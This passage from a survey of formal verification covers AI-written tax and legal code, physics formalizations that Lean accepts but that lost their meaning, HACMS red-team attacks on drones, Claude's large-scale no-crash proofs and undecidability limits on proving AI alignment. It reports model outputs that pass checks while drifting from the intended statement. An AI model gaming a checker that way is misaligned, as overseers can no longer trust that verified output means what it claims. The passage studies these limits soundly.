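| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | not tested | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | not tested | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not tested | not tested | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |
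| Qwen 3.6 8B | not tested | not tested | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Writing a program and repairing it helped every model that was also tested without a program. The case for cell-by-cell repair is weaker, because it helped GPT-5.5 very much, but ordinary self-debugging did better for both Claude models and Kimi K3 and equally well for GPT-6 and Gemini.

The results for tax year 2024 were different. GPT-6 got every return right with cell-by-cell repair and 86.3% with self-debugging. GPT-5.5 did much better with self-debugging (72.5%) than with cell-by-cell repair (35.3%), mainly because one wrong cell in the latter, the refund amount, made every return with a refund incorrect.

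The 2025 percentages also do not fit a test of 51 returns. The percentages for programs are all multiples of 2.5, which fits 40 returns, and those for direct answers are all even, which fits 50. The methods may therefore have been scored on different returns, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

A program that gets every test return right can still be wrong about the law. In 2025, most taxpayers can deduct up to $40,000 of state and local taxes, but this limit falls by 30 cents for every dollar of income above $500,000, until it reaches $10,000. A program that left out the reduction would be correct for everyone who earns less than $500,000, so a test set without richer taxpayers would not reveal the mistake. The 51 test returns left about 27% of the programs' branches untested.

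To look beyond the test returns, the researchers picked 50 cells at random and compared Claude Opus 5.5's code with the reference version. An AI system proved in Lean that the two versions always give the same answer for 43 of the cells, and it found counterexamples for the other seven. Claude's code was wrong in six of those seven. In one, from a Virginia form, it looked for the spouse's date of birth under "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data was "SpouseDOB:", so it never counted a spouse as 65 or older. In the seventh, the reference version was wrong because it gave widowed taxpayers a $400,000 threshold when the instructions specify $200,000.

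### Physics statements that lost their physics

In physics, the first tests measured whether models could prove statements that experts had already formalized. *Lean4Physics* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanPhysBench, a set of 200 statements from university textbooks and competitions. One expert wrote each statement and at least two others checked it. With 16 attempts per statement and a library of units and physical laws, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved 39.5%, Claude Sonnet 4 proved 34.5%, and the best specialized mathematical prover proved 14.5%. Without the library, Gemini's score fell to 7.5% and Claude's to 2%.

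These scores are a poor measure of what AI can prove now. OpenAI's 2026 proof about infinite speeds in the Navier–Stokes equations is far harder than anything in the benchmark. But the benchmark gave the models correct statements to start from, so it did not test whether they could write such statements themselves.

Meadows, Zhang and Freitas tested this harder task in *FormalScience* (2026). A physics expert worked with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for a month to formalize 200 university-level problems, mostly in quantum mechanics and electromagnetism. Lean accepted all 200 proofs, but many of the formal statements had drifted (they no longer meant the same thing as the original problems).

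One problem concerned an oscillator in quantum mechanics. Its position q and momentum p are operators rather than numbers, and the order in which they are multiplied matters. In convenient units, qp − pq = i, where i² = −1. The number operator N, which counts the oscillator's units of energy, is therefore

N = ½(q − ip)(q + ip) = ½(q² + p² + i(qp − pq)) = ½(q² + p² − 1)

The Lean version declared q and p to be complex numbers. For complex numbers, qp − pq is 0, so the same product is ½(q² + p²). The missing ½ corresponds to the energy of a quantum oscillator in its lowest state, which is zero for a classical oscillator. The theorem is true of complex numbers, so Lean's acceptance of it was correct.

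In another problem, an integral disappeared. The task was to find the potential energy of a charge q at a distance r by adding up the work needed to bring it there from very far away. The answer is qφ(r), where φ is the electric potential. The Lean theorem stated only that

q(φ(r) − 0) = qφ(r)

Its proof uses the fact that subtracting zero changes nothing. In a similar case about gravity, the integrals became ordinary real numbers, and the equations between them that contained all the physics became assumptions.

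More than three-quarters of the quantum mechanics proofs replaced physical objects with simpler mathematical ones. About a quarter of the whole collection replaced a calculation with an abstract property, as in the example of the charge. Some differences were harmless. About a third of the proofs reached the original conclusion by a different route, and about a quarter stated assumptions that the physicist had left out, such as a denominator not being zero.

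Meadows and colleagues attribute much of the drift to Mathlib, which did not directly support vector calculus or the usual notation of quantum mechanics. A library that supported both could make some of the shortcuts unnecessary, but a model could still choose the wrong definition when the right one was available.

### Why proofs improve faster than definitions

Krippendorf and colleagues noted that Lean has no check on definitions comparable to its check on proofs. When a proof fails, a model can use the error message to try again, and developers can train models on the attempts that succeed. In a definition, Lean can detect that a formula multiplies things that cannot be multiplied, but not that q should have been defined as an operator.

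A wrong definition can also make a proof easier, so anyone who selects formalizations only because Lean accepts them may end up with statements like the one about subtracting zero. In one test by Meadows and colleagues, models formalized physics statements on their own. Lean accepted 51.5% of the output of Kimina-7B, a small model built for formalization, but a language model used as a judge rated only 10.5% as preserving the logic of the original. Lean accepted only 14.5% of GPT-5.1's output, but the judge rated 76.5% as preserving the logic.

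The judges are an unreliable substitute for Lean. A second language model rated only 28% of the statements in the same GPT-5.1 output as preserving the logic. Both judges rated GPT-5.1 the best of the models, so their scores may be useful for comparing models, but they do not reliably measure how many of its statements were faithful.

### Ways to test a specification

Programmers have the same problem when AI writes their code. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) uses the title term to mean translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a computer can check. These range from a few test cases to complete formal descriptions. Lahiri thinks the main bottleneck is checking that the specification is right, since only the user knows what it should require.

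One method, mutation, starts with examples of correct behaviour. The specification should accept each correct output and reject deliberately altered versions of it. For a program that lists the elements two lists have in common, GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong".

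For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result is [2, 3], and the specification accepts it. It rejects [2, 5] because 5 is not in both lists, and [2, 2] because of the duplicate. But it also accepts two wrong results, [2] and the empty list, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification rejects all four wrong results once it requires that an element appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

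Mutation can reveal a gap only if the tester makes the right kind of change. If the tester had tried only [2, 5] and [2, 2], the original specification would have scored perfectly. The examples must also be correct, and someone who misunderstands the task will write wrong examples as well as a wrong specification.

Another method is to prove characterizing lemmas, which are theorems that a definition should satisfy and that together rule out any other definition. For the repaired specification, one can prove that any two results satisfying it contain the same elements, each exactly once, so they can differ only in order. If the order matters to the user, the specification still lacks a condition.

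Even a single lemma can expose drift, provided someone knows which one to ask for. If the physicist had asked for a proof that qp − pq = i, the formalization of the oscillator would have failed immediately, because qp − pq is 0 for any complex numbers q and p.

A third approach is to ask the user about cases where the candidates disagree. TiCoder generates several candidate programs and looks for inputs on which they give different outputs. For the lists [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], it might ask whether the common elements should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder, though the study was small and used short benchmark problems. Vernie and Grabmair's stories for lawyers work similarly, but they compare readings of a law.

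### Agreement and shared error

Searching for disagreements between versions cannot find a mistake that every version makes. One of Vernie and Grabmair's cases shows this within a single comparison. Under EU consumer law, some contract terms can be unfair only if they were not individually negotiated. A term always counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the consumer could therefore not influence it. A seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated must prove it.

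In the scenario, a gym manager improvises a clause that limits the gym's liability for injuries. The customer has no chance to change it, and the manager cannot prove that it was negotiated. Kimi K2.5's version counted a term as "not individually negotiated" only if it was drafted in advance and negotiation could not be proved, so it classified the clause as fair. GLM-5.1's version required only one of these conditions and classified the clause as unfair, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct. The solver found this difference. But both models had treated advance drafting as part of the definition of "not individually negotiated", when the law gives it only as one case in which a term always counts as such. The solver could not detect that mistake because the two versions agreed on it.

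Agreement between versions is stronger evidence that they are correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each of two versions gives the wrong yes-or-no verdict in 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both versions are wrong in only 1% of cases, so comparing them exposes most of the errors. The comparison exposes none if both are wrong in the same 10% of cases. Language models learn from many of the same texts, so their errors are probably not independent, and lawyers trained in the same tradition may also share some errors.

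Comparing a program with a reference version reveals a mistake only if the mistake is not in both. Bae (2026) points out in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* that a program can score well because it encodes the same reading of the law as the grader's. The reference version's threshold for widowed taxpayers, $400,000, was found to be wrong because Claude's code differed from it. If Claude had also written $400,000, an AI system could have proved the two versions equivalent even though both were wrong.

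## Formal rules and verified systems compared with what happened

Bae checked legal rules against records that other people had produced for their own purposes, in order to expose misreadings that a program shares with its reference version. The main case used the annual reports of Korean listed companies, each of which states whether the company is a small or medium enterprise (SME), a status that brings tax, procurement and financing benefits. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements from 1,677 companies over the fiscal years 2015 to 2023, and wrote a program that derives each company's status from the law.

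### Small-business status in Korea

A Korean company is a small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) if its average revenue over three years is below a ceiling for its industry, its assets are below 500 billion won and it is independent of larger groups. A company that outgrows the ceiling keeps the status for a three-year grace period, but only once. These tests replaced older ones in 2015. A transitional provision let companies that had been SMEs under the old tests keep the status until 31 March 2018. This provision is in an addendum to the amending decree, not in the main text of the law.

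Including the transitional provision, which is in the addendum, raised the share of companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 that Bae's program agreed with from 83–86%, depending on the year, to 89–90%. The revenue ceilings mattered much less. When Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to all the earlier years, only 3.5% of the decisions about size changed, and agreement hardly moved.

Over all nine years, the full program agreed with 89.1% of the statements and disagreed with 1,183. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements, of which 52 remained after corrections to the data. About a third involved companies below the ceiling that said they were not SMEs. These probably belonged to larger groups, and the program leaves out the independence test. In another 27%, the company had probably used up its grace period before the data begin. Most of the disagreement seems to come from missing facts rather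 than misread law, though Bae worked alone and without ownership records.

The addendum also states, ambiguously, that companies it protects "shall not be deemed SMEs" under the grace period. This may mean only that the two protections cannot run at the same time, so a company still too large on 1 April 2018 starts its three-year grace period then. Or it may mean that such a company never gets a grace period and loses its SME status that day. Bae found no court decision or official interpretation that settles the question. The two readings give different answers for 189 statements, and companies followed the stricter reading in 130 of them.

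Several details make this stronger evidence than the count alone. A company that denies being an SME gives up benefits, so it has probably thought about the answer. Six companies stated when their status ended, and all six dates fit the stricter reading. Nine companies claimed the status throughout the three disputed years, but eight of them repeated their previous sentence word for word. A practising lawyer whom Bae consulted also preferred the stricter reading. A court could still choose the other reading, because companies do not decide what the law means.

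The result also depended on extracting the companies' answers correctly. An audit found that Bae's first program got about 2% of them wrong. Before the correction, the two readings were split almost evenly, 104 to 113.

Bae also had four language models write the rule. In one comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash received either a fixed list of articles or a selection that included relevant addenda. With the selection, its programs matched Bae's own program 2.1 percentage points more often, but matched the companies' statements only 0.6 points more often. Part of this difference is unavoidable, because a faithful copy of Bae's program is wrong wherever the original is wrong. Even so, grading only against Bae's program would have overstated the benefit of the selection.

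### German hospitals and US tax returns

In Germany, a hospital may perform certain difficult operations only if it expects to do enough of them. For complex pancreatic surgery, the minimum rose from 10 a year in 2023 to 15 in 2024. The hospital submits a forecast, which health insurers review. Bae compared 7,845 of the resulting decisions with a simple rule that allows the operations if the hospital's past cases reach the minimum or an exception applies.

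The rule matched 83–90% of the decisions, depending on how it counted past cases. A program that always answered "allowed" would have matched 92%, because refusals were rare. The rule identified at least 85% of the refusals, but it also refused many hospitals that were allowed to operate.

Insurers may reject a hospital's forecast only if they have "justified substantial doubts" about it. Of the 201 cases for 2021 in which a hospital was below the minimum and had no exception, 34% ended with permission. For 2024, 68% of 589 such cases did. This wording was in force throughout, although the procedure around it changed and hospitals could for a time cite the pandemic. A program can encode the presumption in the hospital's favour and the steps for challenging it, but not whether a particular doubt is justified. A statistical model might predict the insurers' decisions, but it would describe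 their habits rather than the rule.

For US income tax, Bae compared results on 2,000 invented returns for 2013 to 2022 with those from TAXSIM, a calculator that the National Bureau of Economic Research maintains for researchers. The yearly amounts matter, since applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of the returns.

Programs that a language model wrote from the right year's documents matched TAXSIM to within a dollar on 97% of the returns. For 2013 to 2017, every mismatch came from an approximation in TAXSIM. In those years, people with high incomes lost 2% of their personal exemption for each $2,500, or part of $2,500, of income above a limit, so someone $2,600 over the limit lost 4%. TAXSIM smooths out the steps and would reduce the exemption by 2.08%. The model's programs followed the statute, so in these cases they were more accurate than TAXSIM, which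 was supposed to be the independent check on them.

### French income tax and family benefits

In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) checked their compiler, Mlang, against test cases that the French tax authority's lawyers write by hand. They needed more than a year to find out exactly what the authority's old compiler did. At first they typed invented cases into the public tax simulator, and later the authority let them read the compiler's source code in its offices. One discovery was an odd rounding rule that adds 0.50005 instead of 0.5 before rounding down, so 10.49996 becomes 11.

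Mlang then gave the expected result in all 476 usable test cases. These covered a limited variety of households, and none of the tests the researchers received dealt with tax adjusted after an audit. The researchers therefore used a fuzzer, a program that searches for unusual inputs, to generate about 30,000 more cases. A selection of these exposed a few bugs in Mlang. The official tests also check the compiler more than they check whether the rules follow the law, since the tax authority may have misread the law in the same way when writing both the rules and the tests.

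Accounts differ on which program contained the benefits bug found with Catala. The summary of the 2021 article on Catala by Merigoux and colleagues places it in the "official implementation" of French family benefits, while the body places it more precisely in the source code underlying the government's online simulator, which is part of the public library OpenFisca. The team compared its own program with the simulator and found no differences. The simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so the team read the source code and noticed that it applied an income cap to families with one child in overseas territories, although article L755-12 of the Social Security Code exempts them.

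The bug was therefore in OpenFisca, and presumably in the simulator built on it. It has since been fixed. The article gives no evidence that the separate program that pays the benefits had the same error. The comparison of results had also missed the bug, which was found only because someone who had just formalized the law read the code.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to reclaim welfare payments. The scheme compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their yearly income in tax records. If someone did not explain a difference, it could divide the yearly figure by 26 and treat the result as their income in every fortnight.

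Suppose, with simplified figures, that a benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above $100. A person earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives the benefit for the other 13 fortnights. The tax record shows $26,000, so the average is $1,000 a fortnight:

| | Income in each fortnight on benefits | Benefit due |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | $0 | $500 |
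| After averaging | $1,000 | 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50 |

The program would demand 13 × $450 = $5,850 from someone who had reported everything correctly and owed nothing.

Under the law, each payment depended on the person's income in that fortnight. Averaging is sure to give the right answer only if income is the same all year, which is unlikely for someone who was out of work for part of it. An engineer could easily have proved that the program divided annual income by 26 and applied the income test correctly. The mistake was an assumption about people's earnings, which is part of the domain knowledge K.

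The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before it began, that its method of averaging income did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet indicated that no new legislation was needed. People had to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. From 2017, tribunal members rejected debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, so the rulings stayed largely out of public view. In 2021 a federal judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

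A program that displayed each paragraph of law above its code, as programs written in Catala do, would have made the switch from fortnights to years hard to overlook. But this might not have stopped the scheme, because lawyers had already pointed out the problem to officials.

### Bugs in verified software

Proofs about software can also be compared with how the software behaves. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several computers. All three had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs:

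- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. In one system, a crash at the wrong moment while a server was saving its state could destroy data.
- Three were in specifications. One was meant to ensure that the system carries out each request exactly once, but it also allowed a request to be carried out twice.
- Two were in the tools that run the proof checks. One tool could report success after the program that does the checking had crashed.

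The researchers also looked for errors in the protocols that the proofs covered and found none. All 16 bugs therefore concerned assumptions behind the proofs.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how John Regehr's group fed randomly generated programs to C compilers and reported 325 bugs in 2011. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked correctness proof. The bugs found in CompCert were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. In the middle stages of compilation, where every other compiler had bugs, the group found none in CompCert after about six years of computing time. This is especially good evidence for the value of proofs, because the group ran the same test on verified and unverified compilers.

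### A helicopter under attack

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the HACMS programme to build vehicles that attackers could not take over remotely. At the start, professional security testers had six weeks with each vehicle and its source code, and they found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator and steer it themselves.

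Engineers then replaced much of the quadcopter's software and proved three things about it:

- It has no memory errors, such as writing data beyond the space reserved for it.
- It ignores every message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials.
- Every valid message that reaches it eventually gets a response from the motor controller.

The testers had another six weeks, again with all the source code, and could not break in.

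In the next phase, the engineers used the same methods on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two optional pilots. Its mission computer ran the seL4 kernel, which separated the security-critical code from an ordinary Linux system with unverified software. This time the testers started with full control of the Linux system, but they still could not get into the security-critical part or disturb the flight. On the quadcopter, they launched an attack of this kind in the air and destroyed the camera application, but the aircraft kept flying normally. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

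These trials are more convincing than a proof alone, because skilled opponents tried to find false assumptions and the same kind of attack had succeeded before the changes. But the rules excluded physical access and assumed the hardware was correct, which is not true of every chip. The guarantee about messages does not cover jamming, which stops them from arriving. Six weeks of failed attacks by one team cannot rule out a weakness.

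The last phase went beyond software security by adding a verified "geofence", which overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. In a demonstration, the helicopter stayed inside even with malware on board. The geofence still depends on accurate position data.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Proofs of this kind used to take years. The seL4 team spent 11 person-years writing about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced a much larger set of proofs, written by Anthropic's AI model Claude. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The total given in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) is about 375 times the length of the seL4 proof.

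The specifications came from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs small programs that feed a library large numbers of inputs and watch for crashes. Claude instead proved that certain test programs cannot crash on any input below a set size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the limits:

- The proofs cover 239 test programs, so they do not apply to parts of a library that these programs never use.
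- Each input must be smaller than 64 MB.
- The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V processors, in a model of the processor and of Linux. Most computers and phones use x86 or Arm chips.
- The property is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

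However, a decompression library that never crashes can still return the wrong text, and it would satisfy the property as long as the test did not check the text. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures automated tools detect. A proof can rule them out only after somebody has written those rules down. In at least one case, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows its published standard.

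Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many things when they call software "formally verified". The seL4 proof covers everything its specification requires the kernel to do, while most of the October proofs only rule out crashes. A buyer who hears that both are verified still needs to ask what was proved.

### A specification for PDF

Galois, the company that wrote much of the quadcopter's new software, had much less success with PDF, a format that seems easy to specify because it has a well-maintained standard and a billion devices can open the files. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* describes several years of work on a formal specification with the PDF Association, which maintains the standard, as part of a DARPA project. The result did not match what existing PDF readers do or what the participants thought readers should do, and Galois does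 not know how to produce a better one.

The difficulty comes from files that break the standard. When a file doesn't open, users tend to blame the reader software rather than the program that made the file. Every reader therefore tries to repair faulty files, each slightly differently, so two people may see different content in the same document. Galois could classify some files in a large collection as clearly good and others as clearly malicious, but most were neither. A specification that followed the standard strictly would reject many files that people open every day, but to accept those files, its writers would have to choose between the readers' different repairs.

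Galois lists five features that useful formal specifications often have:

1. They are mathematically clean, so a fairly simple set of mathematical ideas is enough to write them.
2. They are easy to reason about, so people can use them to understand the system.
3. They are encapsulated, with a clear boundary between the system and everything outside it.
4. The system's designers and users broadly agree on them.
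5. They stay stable, so small changes to the system do not require a new specification.

According to Galois, compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels such as seL4 fit this description naturally, and these are also the best-known successes of formal verification. PDF readers have a fairly clear boundary, since a file goes in and a page comes out, but people don't agree on what counts as correct behavior. The 123 libraries avoided that problem because almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash.

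The five features do not always go together. Fisher and colleagues point out that a compiler's correctness can be stated in one sentence (the output must behave as the original program allows), but that nobody can say concisely what makes a microkernel correct. Even a single company may lack agreement on a specification. When Galois finds that a client's system departs from its written specification, the client often replies that the difference doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago.

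Galois argues that for most systems, including web browsers and word processors, nobody can write a precise and coherent specification. One failed project, even a long one, does not establish this. Fisher and colleagues list Quark, a small verified web browser with limited functions, among the successes. Quark is consistent with Galois's weaker claim that many systems have a core that obeys a formal specification, surrounded by behaviour that nobody has decided on. A proof about that core can still be useful.

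### Which failures get reported

Most evidence of this kind comes from people who had a reason to publish it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had an AI model formalize part of the company's software and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, accept that the bugs were real but say that such a run does not show that the remaining code is correct. Someone who tried the same thing and found nothing would be less likely to post about it. Similarly, we can't calculate a success rate from the 123 verified libraries without knowing how many Claude attempted.

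Accident reports are biased in the opposite direction. Investigators examined the Warsaw landing because the aircraft crashed, but nobody writes a report when the same lock on the reversers works as intended. An accident report can show that an assumption failed once, but not how often it fails.

Some failures are never recorded. Fonseca and colleagues found the 16 bugs because they looked for them, and few verified systems have had such an audit. When a Robodebt recipient paid without challenging the debt, there was no tribunal ruling, so for years the number of successful challenges greatly understated the number of wrong debts. Comparisons best avoid this problem when they count both successes and failures in a sample chosen beforehand, as Bae did with the Korean companies and Regehr's group did with random programs.

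## Theorems and arguments about what cannot be specified or decided

Some theorems and philosophical arguments seem to show that nobody can specify or prove safety in the real world. How much each one shows depends on the systems it covers and the idealizations it relies on.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to properties that depend only on the outputs a program gives for its inputs, not on features such as the length of its code. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

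*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which shows that a checker for the property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether any program ever orders an insulin dose above 10 units. To find out whether a program P halts on an input w, we could write a new program that first runs P on w and then, if P halts, orders 20 units. The new program orders more than 10 units exactly when P halts on w, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

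The theorem rules out a single method that always gives the right answer about every program, but it still allows a proof about a particular program, such as seL4, or a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to arbitrary AI models, but also gives the usual reply that developers can choose to build systems only from operations they have already proved aligned. Omohundro likewise argues that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable.

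This avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, but the proof must also cover combinations of operations. Reading a private file and sending an email may each be harmless, but emailing the file is not. It is also unclear how many useful systems engineers can build this way.

Real computers have finite memory, so without new input a program must either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, and in principle somebody could check which. *Origin Gaps and the Eternal Sunshine of the Second-Order Pendulum* (2017) points out that impossibility theorems of this kind usually need an infinity somewhere. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so an exhaustive check is hopeless for most programs.

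### Undecidable properties of matter

The problem remains even when the physical model is complete. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, studied square grids of quantum particles that interact only with their neighbours, in the same way everywhere. Three finite matrices describe such a system completely. Its spectral gap is the difference between its two lowest energies. The system is "gapped" if, as the grid grows, it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap stays above some fixed value, and "gapless" if the energies just above the lowest instead merge into a continuous range.

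For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues construct a system that is gapped if a universal computer halts on input n and gapless if it does not. The lowest-energy state contains a record of the whole computation, and the interactions add energy if the record includes a halt. An algorithm that could classify every such system would therefore solve the halting problem.

The result holds only for an infinite grid. On a finite one, a computer could in principle calculate the gap. But some of these systems look gapless up to an enormous size and then suddenly show a gap, and no algorithm can compute that size in general. The interactions are also highly artificial, and each particle needs a very large number of possible states. Cubitt and colleagues did not know whether the result would still hold after small changes to the interactions.

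In a later version with particles in a single line, the undecidability does not survive even a tiny change in energy. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) explain why in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*. The line divides into segments with a marker at each end, and each segment runs a copy of the computation. If the computation halts, the segment's energy is lowered by an amount that shrinks extremely fast with the segment's length. If each marker adds a fixed amount of energy, however small, this outweighs the reduction in all segments beyond a certain length. Only computations that halt within that length can then affect the gap, and a finite calculation can check those. Whether the grid version is similarly fragile remains open, but Castilla-Castellano and Lucia doubt that such a simple change would disrupt it.

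### Fluids that can compute

Fluid flows can also simulate a computer. In *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020) constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid in which the path of a drifting particle carries out a computation. A particle released at a certain point enters a certain region exactly when the computation halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting point and region, whether the particle will enter that region.

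That flow exists in a curved space. *Computability and Beltrami fields in Euclidean space* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) describes such a flow in ordinary three-dimensional space, but it needs unlimited room and infinite energy. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* (Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to fluids with viscosity, again in specially deformed curved spaces. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) uses a flow that changes over time, in a space of up to about 10³⁵ dimensions.

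The flow in ordinary space also requires impossible precision. Its construction represents each state of the computer by an interval between 0 and 1. If the computer's memory holds the number 10 on each side of its current position, the interval is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵ wide, and with the number 100 on each side, it is about 10⁻²³⁶ wide. If the range from 0 to 1 were a metre long, an atom would span about 10⁻¹⁰ of it. In a finite box whose opposite sides are joined, the same team could simulate only computers with a fixed amount of memory. Those simulations tolerate small disturbances, but questions about them are decidable, though deciding them may take an enormous amount of computation.

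Noise often makes undecidable problems decidable. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, considers systems in which each step may be off by up to ε. A system is robust if every target it cannot reach without error also stays out of reach for some small enough ε. An algorithm can decide reachability in a robust system by running two searches at once, one of which must succeed. The first follows the exact path to see whether it reaches the target, and the second tries smaller and smaller values of ε to prove that it never will.

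Solving these problems may still take far too long. Blanc proves that some of them are as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows moderately with the size of the input. There are also exceptions. *A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) reports that some differential equations can simulate any computer despite noise if their variables can grow without limit.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

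Even when every question about a system is decidable, a forecast may need more accurate measurements than anyone can make. In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. Suppose the error starts at e, doubles every interval τ, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches E. The forecast then stays useful for

t = τ · log₂(E/e)

Making the measurement a thousand times more accurate divides e by 1,000 and extends the forecast by τ · log₂ 1,000, which is almost exactly ten doubling times. That is about 20 days if the error doubles every two days, and about ten seconds if it doubles every second. A millionfold improvement would add only about 20 doubling times.

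This limits predictions of a system's exact state, but other properties may still be provable. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) is chaotic, yet without a motor it can never swing higher than its energy allows. A controller can also keep measuring and correcting the error before it grows, as a driver does to keep a car in its lane.

### Proofs about sets of possible states

If engineers don't know a system's exact state, they can prove safety for a set of states that includes it. The exact set of states a system can reach often has a complicated shape, so they replace it with a larger, simpler set, called an over-approximation. Blanc's noisy system works this way because it contains every path of the exact system. If no path in the larger set is unsafe, the real path is safe too.

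Suppose a robot drives along the diagonal of a square room, from (0, 0) to (10, 10), and a cabinet stands at (2, 8). A method that records only the range of each coordinate, 0 to 10 for both, rejects this safe route because those ranges cover the whole room, including the cabinet. If the method also records the difference between the coordinates, which is always 0 on this route, it can prove that the robot misses the cabinet, though this tighter set takes more work to calculate.

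Over-approximation is much less useful when errors grow quickly. If a set of possible positions starts 1 mm wide and doubles in width every second, it is more than a kilometre wide after 20 seconds. Almost any nearby obstacle would then lie inside it, even one the machine would pass at a safe distance.

By Rice's theorem, a checker for arbitrary programs that always gives a verdict and never accepts an unsafe program must reject some safe ones. For a vehicle, this might mean stopping more often than necessary, but refusing to act can itself be dangerous for a pacemaker or an aircraft in flight.

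### Systems the prover has never seen

One of Omohundro's critics raised a problem that would remain even if computers were infinitely fast. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a program triggers no flaw in any other system on the internet. A series of perfectly ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in an old database server. The property has the form

for every system y and every exchange between the program and y, y does not fail

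If y ranges over all possible systems, the property is false of every program that sends anything, since somebody could build a server that crashes on that message. If y ranges only over the systems actually connected, the property may be true, but proving it would require knowing how those systems behave. Most of them are unknown to the prover, and somebody may connect a new one at any time.

The usual reply is to restrict the interface and assume a contract. Programmers can often prove that their program sends only messages in a fixed format, at a limited rate, and they then assume that every receiving system handles such messages safely. The conclusion follows, but an unknown bug in a server is a breach of this contract, so the programmer has assumed much of what they wanted to prove. The owner could allow connections only to servers with a proof of the contract, but the program would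 then lose access to most of the internet.

The critic thinks the same problem is much worse for synthetic DNA, because no contract specifies how living cells behave. Omohundro again proposes restricting the interface. A synthesis machine could refuse any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a responsible authority. Engineers could try to prove that the machine obeys this rule, but the authority would still have to judge which sequences are safe.

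### Young on self-verification and harm

In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) makes two more general claims, that an AI system cannot feasibly verify its own understanding of its rules and that every specification of harm is incomplete. Young describes the research as ongoing.

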